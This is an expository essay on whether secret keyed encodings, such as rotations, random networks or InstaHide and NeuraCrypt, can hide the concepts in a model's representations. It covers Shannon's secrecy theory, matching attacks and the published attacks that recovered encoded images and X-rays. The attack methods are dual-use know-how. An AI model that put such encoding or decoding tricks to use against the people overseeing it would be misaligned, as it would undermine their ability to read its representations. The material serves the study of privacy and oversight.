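A program can fail to solve a cipher because the program is too weak or because the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Only a lack of information would stop a mapper with unlimited computing power. A reused key usually hides very little from such a mapper. The main exception is when the data has an unusual amount of symmetry.

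### The key's entropy as a ceiling

With C for the concepts, Z for the code and K for the key, the readability gap between the overseer and the mapper is

gap = I(C; Z | K) − I(C; Z).

The first term is the information in the code for somebody who knows K. Suppose the keeper draws the key at random, without looking at the concepts, so that I(C; K) = 0. (Otherwise the key could simply be a list of the poisonous compounds, and the overseer would be reading the key instead of the code.)

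The information that the code and the key together give about the concepts is the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. Starting with the key gives

I(C; Z, K) = I(C; K) + I(C; Z | K) = I(C; Z | K),

and starting with the code gives

I(C; Z, K) = I(C; Z) + I(C; K | Z).

Both lines measure the same quantity, so

gap = I(C; K | Z) ≤ H(K | Z) ≤ H(K).

The key equivocation, H(K | Z), is the uncertainty about the key that remains after the mapper has seen the code. The first inequality holds because learning the concepts cannot remove more uncertainty about the key than remains. The second holds because seeing the code cannot, on average, make the mapper less certain about the key.

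A mapper given the key would know everything the overseer knows, so its disadvantage cannot exceed its uncertainty about the key. A reference set R usually lowers this upper bound further, to H(K | Z, R).

Now suppose the keeper encodes n items under one key, and let C and Z stand for all their concepts and all their codes. By the same derivation, the total gap is at most H(K), which does not grow with n. The average gap per item is therefore at most H(K)/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

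This limit comes closest to the universal result that the pessimistic argument lacked. Its derivation does not rely on geometry, and it covers every encoding, including ones nobody has invented. But it limits only what a key can hide from a mapper with unlimited computing power. Homomorphic encryption with a short key is subject to the same limit, yet it still hides data from every feasible program that lacks the key, if its hardness assumption is right.

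A secret rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that the keeper draws each parameter to a precision of 16 bits and the overseer reads 100 bits of concepts from each item. The key then contains about 4.7 million bits, so the ceiling would allow it to hide everything the overseer reads from the first 47,000 items. With a million items, the overseer reads 100 million bits and the mapper must get at least 95 million of them, which leaves an average gap of at most 4.7 bits per item.

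The ceiling shows when secrecy must start to fail, but a real key can fail much sooner. Dar's method found nearly the whole map between two text encoders from about 26,000 texts on each side. Storing the key at 32 bits per parameter would double the ceiling but add little secrecy, because digits too fine to change the codes hide nothing. The exact gap, I(C; K | Z), excludes those digits.

A keeper can raise the ceiling by continually adding new key, as GELO does when it draws a fresh mixing matrix for every batch.

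### What Shannon proved about ciphers

The same limit appears in the founding paper of mathematical cryptography. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), proved that an analyst's uncertainty about a message never exceeds the analyst's uncertainty about the key, and that the latter never rises, on average, as more text arrives. (One might guess that he was applying his theory of information to a new subject. As Diffie (2015) recounts, the theory in fact grew out of a classified report on cryptography that Shannon wrote in 1945.)

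Shannon called a system perfectly secret if seeing the encoded message leaves the probability of every possible message unchanged. Such a system needs at least as many keys as there are messages. Every original message must be able to produce a given encoded message, or the analyst could rule some originals out. A single key cannot turn two originals into the same encoded message, because the receiver could not then tell them apart, so each original needs a different key to produce it.

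The masked digits described earlier meet this standard. So does Shannon's smallest example, in which the only messages are "yes" and "no" and a one-bit key determines which of them is encrypted as 0.

One bit of key can completely conceal one bit of message if the sender first removes whatever is predictable in the message. If one compound in twenty is poisonous, the label "poisonous or not" contains 0.286 bits. The 4.7 million bits in the illustrative rotation could therefore conceal this label for about 16 million compounds, if the keeper used them as masks. So a short key is not the rotation's weakness. But masking the label would protect it only if the rest of the code did not reveal it, and a mapper can infer a good deal about whether a compound is poisonous from its structure.

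With a reused key, perfect secrecy soon ends. Shannon worked through a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same secret number of places in the alphabet. There are 26 keys, so the uncertainty starts at 4.7 bits. He took a passage beginning "creases to" and calculated from tables of letter frequencies how likely each key was after each new letter. Converted from his decimal digits into bits, the uncertainty fell like this:

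| Letters seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the key (bits) | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

After four letters, the wrong reading, PERN, had a probability of 63%, and the correct one, CREA, had 37%. After the fifth letter, only CREAS remained possible.

The uncertainty falls because English is redundant. A letter could carry up to log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits if all sequences were equally likely, but most sequences of letters are not English. Write D for the redundancy, the number of bits per letter that the language leaves unused. Shannon showed that for a typical complicated cipher the key equivocation after N letters is roughly

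H(K | Z) ≈ H(K) − D·N

until it gets close to zero. He called the length at which the solution becomes unique the unicity distance. It is about H(K)/D.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with the same substitute throughout. There are 26! possible keys, and log₂ 26! is about 88 bits. A common later estimate puts the redundancy of English at 3.2 bits a letter, which gives 88/3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon used a lower figure, about 2.3 bits, because he counted only patterns that extend over about eight letters. Dividing by 2.3 gives 38 letters. But a short text leaves out some letters and so doesn't use the whole key, and Shannon lowered his estimate to about 27 to allow for this. He found that texts of 30 letters nearly always had one solution, while those of 20 usually had several.

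The same arithmetic applies to AloePri, which replaces every token in a user's text with another. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000! permutations, or about 1.5 million bits of key, and each token could carry up to 16.6 bits. If, for illustration, a good model of the language leaves only 5 bits of uncertainty about each next token, the redundancy is nearly 12 bits per token and the unicity distance is about 130,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Common tokens would become readable much earlier. Once a server has seen that much text under one cipher, it has enough information to read the text, and only a lack of skill or effort could prevent it.

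Shannon distinguished "theoretical secrecy", which he measured in bits, from "practical secrecy", which he measured by the work a solution takes. Trying the keys of a substitution cipher one by one, at a million a second, would take trillions of years, but 88 tests would be enough if each halved the remaining possibilities. Counting letter frequencies in 200 letters of text removes about 40 of the 88 bits of uncertainty about the key at once. Shannon thought the crucial weakness of most ciphers was that an analyst can test part of the key without knowing the rest. Dar's method exploits a similar weakness in rotations by matching twenty broad themes before comparing individual texts.

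Another of Shannon's results can be used to work out exactly what a secret rotation reveals. He called a cipher pure if it meets two conditions. All keys must be equally likely, and encoding with one key, decoding with a second and encoding with a third must always have the same effect as encoding with some single key. In a pure cipher, an encoded message reveals only which class of originals it belongs to. Within that class, the analyst can do no better than rank the originals by how likely they were before the message was seen.

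Simple substitution is pure, and the class consists of all messages with the same pattern of repeated letters. Shannon's theorem is about finite sets of keys, but the argument also works for rotations and reflections drawn uniformly at random. The class is then all clouds with the same table of inner products, XᵀX, and a mapper with unlimited computing power learns only that table. Whether it can then name the concepts depends on what it already expects the cloud to look like, based on its reference set.

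### Symmetric data

The mapper could use distances to identify all four codes when iron, copper, salt and sugar lay at uneven intervals on a line, but it can't if they sit at the corners of a square, in that order around it. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the four codes, the mapper can rule out 16, because the distances show which codes are diagonally opposite and it knows that iron belongs opposite salt. The other 8 fit equally well, because they correspond to the four rotations and four reflections of the square.

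The mapper's uncertainty therefore falls from 4.6 bits to 3, and neither more precise distance measurements nor more computation can reduce it further. If the mapper learns which code stands for iron, it also knows which stands for salt, and two possibilities remain. Learning which code stands for copper as well would leave only one.

Symmetry also makes the average gap per item misleading. Suppose the code describes each compound by one number, as likely to be positive as negative, and the keeper multiplies every number by 1 or −1, depending on one secret coin toss. The concept is whether the original number was positive. As with the reused coin toss for metals, the mapper can sort the compounds into two groups but cannot tell which group is positive. From n compounds, the overseer reads n bits and the mapper reads n − 1. The total gap is 1 bit, the most a one-bit key allows, but with a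 thousand compounds the average gap is only 0.001 bits per compound.

Yet the mapper's best guess about any single compound is right only half the time. It lacks the same bit for every compound, so the key hides only one bit about the whole set, but that is enough to hide each compound's label completely when it is considered alone. An overseer who cares about naming could reasonably measure secrecy per compound. The protection is fragile, though, because one labelled compound lets the mapper work out the other 999.

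Shannon called a system strongly ideal if the analyst's uncertainty about the key (the key equivocation) never falls, however much text the analyst collects. He proved that a system is strongly ideal exactly when, for any two keys, encoding with one and decoding with the other doesn't change the probability of any message. A simple substitution cipher would be strongly ideal if all letters were equally likely and independent, because the text would have no redundancy for the analyst to use.

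Real data seldom meet the condition exactly, and a mapper with many codes can detect small departures from it. Shannon calculated the equivocation, or remaining uncertainty, for a one-bit key applied to a language with two letters of unequal frequency. The earlier coin toss that swapped metals and non-metals is such a key. If nine samples in ten are metals, his formula gives 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the toss after one sample, 0.04 after five and 0.003 after ten. If the imbalance is much smaller, the mapper needs more samples. With 51% metals and 10,000 samples, a mapper that takes the larger group to be the metals is right about 98% of the time.

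A designer could try to create the symmetry. Shannon's method was to remove the redundancy from the message and then apply almost any simple cipher, but he was not enthusiastic about it. The designer has to study the language closely, the machinery becomes complicated, and an error in one transmitted letter spoils the text around it. The system also becomes vulnerable again if the statistics of the messages change or the analyst has reason to expect a particular word. The chemistry AI's developers would face the same problem whenever they encoded a new kind of compound under an old key.

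### Which clouds conceal a rotation

The condition for a strongly ideal system explains why a round cloud protects a secret rotation. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud, every coordinate follows the same bell curve, independently of the others. With coordinates of average size 1, the probability density of a point x is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖x‖²/2),

where d is the number of dimensions. The formula contains x only through its length, and a rotation Q preserves length, so p(Qx) = p(x). The density of a whole collection of independent points is the product of their densities, which a rotation also leaves unchanged. The codes are therefore equally probable under every key. They share no information with it, and H(K | Z) = H(K) for any number of items.

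One labelled example does not end this secrecy, as it did with the sign flip. Each known pair of an original and its code fixes the rotation along one direction only. After 100 known pairs in 768 dimensions, the rotation still has 222,778 free parameters, about three-quarters of the total. (A mapper that wants to recognize only poison has an easier task, because it needs to find one direction and not the whole rotation.)

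Almost any other cloud reveals part of the key. Suppose each item has two coordinates, each set to 1 or −1 by an independent coin toss, so the items fall on the four corners of a square. If the keeper turns the square by 45 degrees, the coordinates become 1.41, 0 or −1.41. A mapper that knows the original values can turn the square back until every coordinate is 1 or −1 again. Eight positions satisfy this, and they differ only in the order and signs of the axes.

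Pierre Comon proved the general result in 1994, giving independent component analysis its theoretical basis. If the coordinates are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the original axes are the only ones along which they are independent, so the data determine those axes up to order, sign and scale. A rotation does not change scale, so only order and sign remain unknown.

The order of the axes is hidden only if the coordinates all have the same distribution, and the signs only if each distribution is symmetric about zero. For a key that can be any rotation or reflection in 768 dimensions, again at 16 bits per parameter, a mapper that knows the distribution of the data and has unlimited codes is left with the following uncertainty:

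| Data | What stays hidden | Key equivocation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with equal spread in every direction | the whole key | about 4.7 million bits |
| Independent, non-Gaussian coordinates, all with the same symmetric distribution | order and signs of the axes | about 7,000 bits |
| Gaussian with a different spread along each axis | signs of the axes | 768 bits |
| No symmetry | nothing | 0 bits |

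Liu and colleagues' attack handles the case in the third line by comparing spreads. It could also recover the signs because the census records were lopsided along the axes. A keeper can remove the differences in spread by stretching the data until the spread is equal in every direction. But the stretched data has the same shape from every direction only if it was Gaussian to begin with, and stretching changes the distances that the task may depend on.

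A trained network's embeddings usually form uneven clusters, which have little symmetry, so most of a 4.7-million-bit key may hide nothing. But parts of the data can still be symmetric. If two groups of compounds have the same internal structure and the same relations to everything else, the mapper cannot tell from the codes alone which group is which.

### Noisy copies and an unknown rotation

A perfectly round cloud no longer protects the rotation if the mapper holds copies of the same items. Even and colleagues analyse this case, with an unknown rotation Q, an unknown order π and random noise of size σ. The points come from an isotropic Gaussian whose coordinates have a typical size of 1, so σ = 0.1 means noise a tenth as large as the signal. Finding Q and π together is called the Procrustes–Wasserstein problem.

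Their main theorem concerns the pair of rotation and ordering that fits the data best. It applies if d ≥ 2 log n, where n is the number of items and the logarithm is natural. For a million items this means at least 28 dimensions, so 768 is plenty. With a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, the share of items that the best fit matches wrongly is at most

max(60σ², c₁·d/n, c₂·log n/(d·log d)),

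where c₁ and c₂ are constants whose values the theorem does not give. With 768 dimensions and a million items, d/n is about 0.0008 and log n/(d·log d) about 0.003, so unless the constants are large, the noise term decides. To guarantee that 90% of the matches are right, σ has to be below about 0.04. Above 0.13, the guarantee is empty. A second bound shows that the estimated rotation also approaches the true one as the noise shrinks and the number of items grows.

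The known limits allow far more noise if the mapper already knows the rotation and only has to find the order. In high dimensions, perfect matching is possible if σ is less than about ½·√(d/log n), according to a result by Kunisky and Niles-Weed that Even and colleagues cite. For 768 dimensions and a million items, this limit is 3.7, so the noise can be nearly four times as large as the signal.

A rough calculation shows how the mapper can find the correct matching despite so much noise. After undoing the known rotation, the mapper scores a proposed matching by adding up the inner products of each code with its proposed partner. This score is reliable because it combines weak evidence from 768 dimensions. If two items swap their correct partners, the score falls by 1,536 on average, twice the number of dimensions. At σ = 3.7, noise typically changes this difference by about 205, so it would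 have to be 7.5 times its typical size to make the swap look like an improvement. A million items make about 500 billion pairs, and the largest chance deviation among that many is about 7 times the typical size, so a wrong swap is unlikely to outscore the correct matching.

Matching is guaranteed to tolerate noise up to σ = 3.7 when the rotation is known and 0.13 when it is unknown, but the true limit for an unknown rotation may be much higher. Neither the theorem nor its proof shows that matching becomes impossible when σ is 0.2 or 2. A million items supply 768 million noisy coordinates for estimating the rotation's 294,528 parameters, so one might expect an unknown rotation to reduce the tolerable noise only slightly.

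The results for low dimensions, where d is much smaller than log n, suggest the same thing. In Even and colleagues' summary of earlier work, the noise condition for perfect matching is that σ must be much smaller than n^(−2/d), whether the mapper knows the rotation or has only the two tables of inner products.

Noise at σ = 3.7 would be useless as a defence because it also hurts the overseer and the model. Suppose the overseer reads a concept from the sign of one coordinate. Every reading is correct without noise, about 97% are correct at σ = 0.1, and only 58% are correct at σ = 3.7, where guessing would give 50%. The mapper could still match all million items, because a match uses all 768 coordinates at once. If the overseer read a concept from many coordinates, noise would cause fewer errors, but the mapper would also be more likely to recognize the concept. The keeper could generate the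 noise from a secret so that the overseer can subtract it, but the model would still have to work with the noisy version, and the secret would have to grow with the number of items to resist a mapper with unlimited computing power.

In low dimensions, a mapper can also read concepts at noise levels too high for exact matching. A million points in three dimensions have close neighbours, so noise easily makes one look like another. A mapper can match nearly all of them correctly only if σ is well below n^(−1/d), which is 0.01 here. But Even and colleagues prove that it can recover the rotation approximately, and assign most items to partners near the right ones, if σ is small compared with 1/√d, or about 0.58. Their estimator counts the points in narrow cones around different directions and looks for the rotation that makes the counts in the two clouds agree. A mapper that has found the rotation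 can read the concepts, even if it still confuses one compound with a similar one.

These theorems describe the best fit but do not provide a way to find it in a reasonable time. The mapper can easily find either the order or the rotation if it knows the other. A standard matrix calculation gives the rotation, and finding the best order takes a number of steps proportional to n³. If the mapper knows neither, the problem is equivalent to matching two tables of inner products, which is a case of the quadratic assignment problem. That problem is NP-hard in general, so researchers do not expect any method to solve every instance quickly.

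Pal, Sen and Wong (2025), in *On the Wasserstein alignment problem*, study a wider family of such problems and find that they are generally non-convex, so a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a poor map. They also show that a best map exists under mild conditions but need not be the only one. Symmetric data, for example, can have several equally good maps. Adamo, Corneli and colleagues (2025), in *An in depth look at the Procrustes-Wasserstein distance*, prove that the smallest possible misfit between two clouds is zero only if they are the same up to rotation, reflection and order. A mapper that finds a perfect fit has therefore found either the right map or one that symmetry makes indistinguishable from it. When they ran the usual algorithm, which alternates between improving the order and the rotation, its success depended on where it started.

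The Ping-Pong algorithm of Even and colleagues alternates in this way. It begins with an easier version of the problem that allows fractional matches. In experiments with at most a few hundred points, it mostly did better than an earlier method, but their proof covers only a single round, and only when the noise is extremely small.

A mapper with unlimited computing power could simply try every order. For a mapper with an ordinary computer, worst-case hardness is weak evidence of protection, because most practical cases may still be easy. Dar's approximate solver handled a quadratic assignment of twenty landmarks within seconds, using embeddings with uneven clusters, which a perfectly round cloud lacks.

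## Whether a model can learn from a code without exposing it

Most of the methods so far start with a trained model. AloePri's users disguise the model's weights, and homomorphic encryption is mostly used to run the model. But the developers of the chemistry AI might want to train it on keyed codes from the start, so that it never handles a compound in readable form. If a model can learn from the codes without the key, the codes must have some structure that is usable without it. Pessimists expect that structure to also expose the overseer's concepts, while designers of keyed encoders hope to limit it to what the task needs.

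### Learning as a test for randomness

Suppose the keeper publishes codes for many compounds, each labelled with whether the compound melts above 500 degrees. A model without the key trains on them and then labels 1,000 new codes, half from compounds that melt above 500 degrees. If the codes looked random, the model could only guess and would get 500 right, give or take 16. If it gets 550 right, the codes are almost certainly not random. Training a model and counting its correct answers can therefore distinguish codes from random strings. Detecting a smaller advantage over guessing would only require more test items.

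Semantic security means that no feasible test of this kind works. So a code that looks random to every efficient observer also defeats every efficient learner without the key, however many labelled examples it gets. (Training under homomorphic encryption avoids this limit because the learned weights and the answers are encrypted too.)

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used the connection between cryptography and learning in the late 1980s to show that some simple rules are hard to learn. In Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, for example, anyone can use the public key to encrypt zeros and ones, and so make as many labelled examples as they like. The rule for recovering the bit from a ciphertext is simple for someone who knows the secret primes, but a learner that could find it from examples would break the encryption. Kearns and Valiant showed that even short logical formulas are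 hard to learn if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard. In a 1991 survey of the connection, Ronald Rivest pointed out that an analyst who works out a key from known messages and their encrypted versions is learning an unknown function from examples.

*Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which two standard learning programs tried to sort encrypted items into ten classes. They were nearly always right with the masking key, but only about one time in ten without the key, even with a very large training set. One would expect this result from a code that looks random, though the paper acknowledges that the failure of two programs doesn't prove that a scheme is secure.

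A code that an ordinary model can learn from must look non-random in at least one respect, so it cannot be as secure as encryption. It could still meet the weaker standard of revealing only the label.

### One compound in a thousand

Instance encoding is a way to train on private data without specialized software. The keeper transforms each training example and publishes the result, and anyone can then train an ordinary model on it. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proves three theorems about how much privacy this can offer. In these theorems, the attacker only has to tell which of two inputs the keeper encoded. The encoder can use randomness but has no secret key, so the attacker can run it too.

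The most general theorem covers every encoder, including one that processes the whole dataset at once. If a model trained on the codes can label unencoded items slightly better than by guessing, then an attacker can find two datasets that differ only in one item, whose label is the same in both, and tell their encodings apart slightly better than by guessing.

The proof starts with two datasets. One labels compounds "yes" if they melt above 500 degrees, and the other labels them "yes" if they don't. The attacker trains a model on an encoded version of one of them, without knowing which, and tests the model on 1,000 compounds with known melting points. If the model gets most of them right, the attacker has the first dataset, and if it gets most of them wrong, the attacker has the second.

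This doesn't yet show a loss of privacy, because the two datasets have opposite labels, and the labels are meant to be learnable. So the proof connects them through two intermediate datasets, using another rule, such as whether the compound contains a metal:

| Dataset | Compounds included | "Yes" means |
|---|---|---|
| A | all | melts high |
| B | metal compounds that melt high, others that melt low | melts high, and contains a metal |
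| C | metal compounds that melt low, others that melt high | melts low, and contains a metal |
| D | all | melts low |

Each dataset shares a rule with the next one in the table. "Yes" means a high melting point in both A and B, a metal in both B and C, and a low melting point in both C and D. The attacker's test gives very different results on A and D, so at least one pair of neighbours must account for a third or more of the difference. The attacker can then turn one dataset in that pair into the other by replacing one compound at a time. With n compounds, at least one replacement must account for at least 1/n of the pair's difference.

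The attacker's advantage is therefore at least (0.99 − 2δ)/3n, where δ is the probability that training fails. Advantage here is how much more often the attacker answers "the first dataset" when that is right than when it is wrong. With n = 1,000 compounds and training that never fails, the advantage is at least 0.033 percentage points. An advantage of that size means the code can't meet the standard cryptographers set for encryption, though few chemists would worry about a difference so small.

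The theorem requires at least two concepts that the model might have to learn. If everyone knew in advance which concept the model had to learn, the encoder could publish a description of it and leave out the data.

### Many concepts from one code

The attack is much stronger if the keeper encodes each item separately and a model can learn many different concepts from the same codes. The attacker picks m concepts, labels some compounds for each, encodes the compounds and trains one classifier per concept on the codes. Given the code of one of two compounds, the attacker runs all m classifiers on it and compares their answers with the true labels for the first compound. If they mostly agree, the attacker guesses the first compound, and otherwise the second.

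Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no concepts, each true of half the compounds, and the classifiers are right 90% of the time. On average, their answers will match the right compound on 90 concepts and an unrelated one on 50. An attacker can therefore easily tell two codes apart using all 100 concepts, even if one concept would barely distinguish them.

Carlini and colleagues prove that the advantage is at least

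0.99 − ε/γ,

where ε is the classifiers' average error rate. The number γ measures how varied the concepts are. Whatever list of m answers one writes down, 99% of compounds must differ from it on at least a share γ of the concepts. For independent concepts that are each true of half the compounds, and classifiers that are right 90% of the time, the formula gives:

| Concepts | γ | Guaranteed advantage |
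|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | none |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| no limit | approaches 0.5 | approaches 0.79 |

The real advantage may be larger, because the proof allows for all the classifiers failing on the same compounds, in which case adding more would not help. If their errors were independent, an attacker with 100 classifiers would almost never be wrong. The difference is greater for weak classifiers. If each is right only 60% of the time, the guaranteed advantage stays below 0.19 however many there are, but a thousand with independent errors would distinguish two compounds reliably.

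### One concept, and a choice between two outcomes

A keeper might avoid this attack by designing a separate code for each task. In the extreme case, the code for a compound is just its label. Compounds with the same label then have the same code, so the attacker learns nothing beyond the label, and a model that reads the label is always right. No theorem can rule out private learning from a code like this, but encoding a compound this way requires already having its label.

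The third theorem shows that a private code for a single concept always comes close to this case. Suppose a model trained on the codes labels them correctly 90% of the time. To label a new compound, the attacker encodes it many times with fresh randomness, runs the model on each code and takes a majority vote. If the model labels 60% of a compound's codes correctly, a majority vote over 101 of them gives the correct label about 98% of the time.

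If this works for nearly all compounds, the attacker has turned a 90% classifier into a nearly perfect one, using only the encoder and the training examples. If it doesn't, some compounds must have codes that the model labels correctly no more than about half the time, while others with the same label have codes that it labels correctly at least about 90% of the time. The attacker finds one of each, submits them as the pair, and receives the code of one. If the model labels that code correctly, it more likely belongs to the easier compound. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the two rates, about 0.4. In general it is at least ½ − ε − τ, where ε is the model's error rate on codes and τ is the error allowed in the nearly perfect classifier.

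If a task is so hard that nobody can build a classifier with more than 95% accuracy, its codes cannot be both private and very useful for learning. Carlini and colleagues write that private learning would then be limited to around 50% accuracy on the encoded data, no better than guessing.

All three theorems are about telling codes apart, and none shows that an attacker can name what a code stands for. Carlini and colleagues say their results leave open whether some encoding can prevent an attacker from recovering the original items. The attack with many classifiers does read concepts from a code, but only because the attacker could make labelled codes to train on. A secret key prevents this unless the attacker has chosen-plaintext access or the keeper publishes labels with the codes.

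### A hundred images from five thousand encodings

The same paper describes an attack on InstaHide, an instance-encoding scheme that won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. InstaHide blends two private images with several public ones in random proportions, then flips the sign of each pixel at random. Its designers released 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images and challenged others to recover the originals. Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical versions of all 100 in under an hour.

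The attackers first replaced every pixel by its absolute value. This turns both 0.4 and −0.4 into 0.4, so the random signs no longer matter. They then trained a neural network on other images to judge whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time, and a second network that compared an encoding with four others at once was right 96% of the time. This let them group the encodings by private image, then solve equations to recover each one. Each private image appeared in about a hundred blends, and the public images in those blends acted as noise that largely averaged out.

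InstaHide blends private images and mixes their labels in the same proportions, because a model needs to know that an encoding is, say, 30% cat and 20% lorry. The scheme published these labels, and attackers used the proportions in them to help undo the code.

Blending more images would make the attack work better, because the sum of many public images is closer to simple random noise. The scheme's designers had suggested that it would make the scheme more secure. Publishing only one encoding of each private image is not a reliable defence either. In a test with three public images in each blend, an attacker who had the whole set of public images identified all three for 69 out of 100 encodings and could then subtract them to recover the private image.

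Without ever seeing the originals, the attackers used the codes alone to do much more than tell them apart. But the encoder was simple and had no lasting key. The random signs changed with every encoding, and the scheme's security depended on nobody being able to work backwards from them.

### X-rays behind a random network

The following year, *NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a keyed scheme to let hospitals publish X-rays for anyone to train on without revealing which patient each one came from. The hospital's key is an untrained neural network with random weights. The hospital cuts each X-ray into 256 patches, passes them through the network, adds a secret marker for each patch's position and shuffles the patches. It then publishes the resulting codes with their diagnoses.

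Models learned from these codes about as well as from the originals. Yala and colleagues scored the models by how often they ranked a patient with a condition above one without it, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For X-rays from one hospital, the average over five conditions was 80 with or without the encoding. For another hospital, it was 79 with the encoding and 77 without. The two hospitals could also pool their codes despite using different secret networks, which raised the score to 82.

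The paper also contains a proof about an ideal encoder. In a simple example, there are only six possible X-rays. A, B and C are healthy, while D, E and F show a disease. A key that shuffles all six at random would hide everything, but a model could not learn from the codes. Even if it knew the labels of five codes, it could work out the sixth only from the fact that three of the X-rays are healthy. If the key instead shuffles the healthy X-rays among themselves and the diseased ones among themselves, the code for B might be C. Every code for a healthy X-ray is then itself a healthy X-ray, so a model can learn to recognize disease exactly as it would from the originals. But someone without the key who sees the code C learns only that the original was healthy.

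Yala and colleagues prove that the ideal encoder is perfectly private for any finite set of images. Each possible original dataset is as probable given the codes as it is given the labels alone, even for an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the label of every possible image. The keyholder can reverse the shuffle and recover every original. In theory, then, the ideal encoder meets all three demands for a single task label, because the model can learn the label, and the overseer can read everything else but the mapper cannot.

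The hospital can't build the ideal transformation, because that would require knowing every possible X-ray and its diagnosis. Yala and colleagues substituted a random neural network. They had shown that applying one family of secret transformations after another never reduces privacy, so they stacked several layers, hoping to get close to the ideal. They stated that the proof doesn't cover the network itself.

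Yala and colleagues tested the network against an attacker who had all the original X-rays and all the codes, but did not know which belonged together. The attacker tried to train a copy of the secret network whose outputs had the same overall distribution as the real codes. Against an encoder with one linear layer, the copy's error was 0.43 times the error from always predicting the average code. Against NeuraCrypt with seven layers, it was 4.44 times as large. This failure showed little about whether better attacks would work, and they released a public challenge to encourage people to find them.

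### Matching 14,643 X-rays

Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved one part of the challenge, which was to match 14,643 X-rays to their codes, given both sets in an unknown order. Yala and colleagues gave their own attacker the same known-plaintext access without pairs. The new attack matched every image in less than six hours on one machine.

The attackers generated many random networks with the same design as the encoder and used them to train a program to detect whether an image patch and an encoded patch matched. The program used summary statistics that don't depend on the order of the numbers, such as their average and spread. Its accuracy reached 80% when half the pairs were genuine. Combining the evidence from all 256 patches in an image raised the accuracy to over 95% for whole images.

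With 10,000 candidates for each code, even a 1% error rate leaves about a hundred false matches, and the attackers' first attempt paired only a few percent of the images correctly. But they could also undo the shuffling of the patches. The network had added the same marker to all patches from the same position, so those patches resembled each other across X-rays even after encoding. Putting the patches back in order made the comparison more accurate, and repeating these steps improved the matches until all of them were right.

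The attackers could also recover the key. One X-ray with its code supplies about half a million numbers, and the secret network has about 30 million weights, so about 60 correct pairs are enough to determine it. The attackers could train a copy of the network on the matched pairs and use it on X-rays the hospital encodes later.

Carlini and colleagues also proved a theorem about the ideal encoder. Suppose someone could run it under keys of their choice. They could take one healthy X-ray and one that shows the disease, and encode each under thousands of different keys. The ideal encoder turns any healthy X-ray into a random healthy X-ray, so two labelled images are enough to produce a complete training set. In the example with six X-rays, the codes of A would include A, B and C. If a learner does even slightly better than chance with this training set, they could make it nearly perfect by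 encoding each new X-ray under many keys and taking a majority vote.

Whoever builds the ideal encoder must therefore already know the concept the model is supposed to learn. If the hospital could shuffle healthy X-rays only with other healthy X-rays, without making mistakes, it would not need anyone to train a classifier. Carlini and colleagues add that a similar result holds for encoders that are only approximately ideal.

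They also point out that their 2020 theorems apply to keyed encoders if the attacker can get other items encoded under the same key. A secret key therefore protects instance encoding from those attacks only as long as outsiders can't do this.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Carlini and colleagues' paper includes a reply from NeuraCrypt's designers, who said that the main challenge remained unsolved. They had designed NeuraCrypt for a hospital that publishes codes and keeps the originals. They argued that a realistic attacker would have the codes and some X-rays from other sources, since someone who already had all the originals would have no reason to attack. They blamed the break on their choice of activation function, ReLU, and argued that the proof about the ideal encoder did not rule out neural networks in general as encoders.

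Carlini and colleagues answered that the ideal privacy described in the NeuraCrypt paper would have prevented the matching attack. They considered letting an attacker match thousands of images that someone else chose much worse than failing cryptographers' usual test with two named items. As with the rotated hospital records, a patient would also have at least her own original.

They also argued that the code-only challenge was a poor test of privacy. In their version, the attacker has to predict how the secret encoder would encode new images. A scheme could publish each original image next to a long string of random-looking bits that depends on the image and the key. Nobody without the key could predict the bits, so the scheme would pass the test while revealing every image. The designers replied that an attacker could also solve their challenge by recovering the original images. Under that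 rule, the scheme would fail immediately. The counterexample therefore shows a flaw in one way of scoring the challenge, but it doesn't show that protection against code-only access is worthless.

A thief with a stolen database has only this kind of access. Carlini and colleagues concede that their attack doesn't work in this case, and say NeuraCrypt can be used safely for now if the hospital releases only codes. But a hospital can't take back data it has published, so an attack discovered ten years later would expose the same patients.

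Nobody seems to have published a solution to the code-only challenge since then, and Carlini and colleagues chose not to attempt one. The lack of a solution is only weak evidence that the challenge is hard, because after 2021 researchers had little reason to work on a scheme that had already failed in another setting.

The mathematics of random networks gives some reason to expect a solution. If two inputs to a wide random ReLU layer are at an angle θ, the angle θ′ between the outputs is very nearly given by

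cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π,

with θ in radians. The secret weights don't appear in this formula. Angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees become about 28, 52 and 71 degrees under almost any key, so the layer compresses angles but keeps them in order. Further layers compress them more. A random network of this kind therefore behaves rather like a secret rotation, in that it hides the coordinates and leaves most of the relational geometry in place. A mapper with other X-rays could calculate what the angles should look like after encoding and try to align the two sets. NeuraCrypt's position markers, added constants and shuffled patches would make this more difficult, and nobody has shown that it works.

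### Training the encoder to resist

Several of NeuraCrypt's designers tried again with *Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022), an encoder that is only partly random. It alternates random layers, which serve as the key, with layers trained to make the codes hard to match to their images. During training, one network tries to pair images with codes, and the trained layers change to defeat it. Other networks try to reconstruct the images from the codes under a few fixed keys, and the trained layers must keep this possible so that the codes keep the information a diagnosis needs. The trained layers are public, and training them required no private data because Yala and colleagues used a public collection of X-rays.

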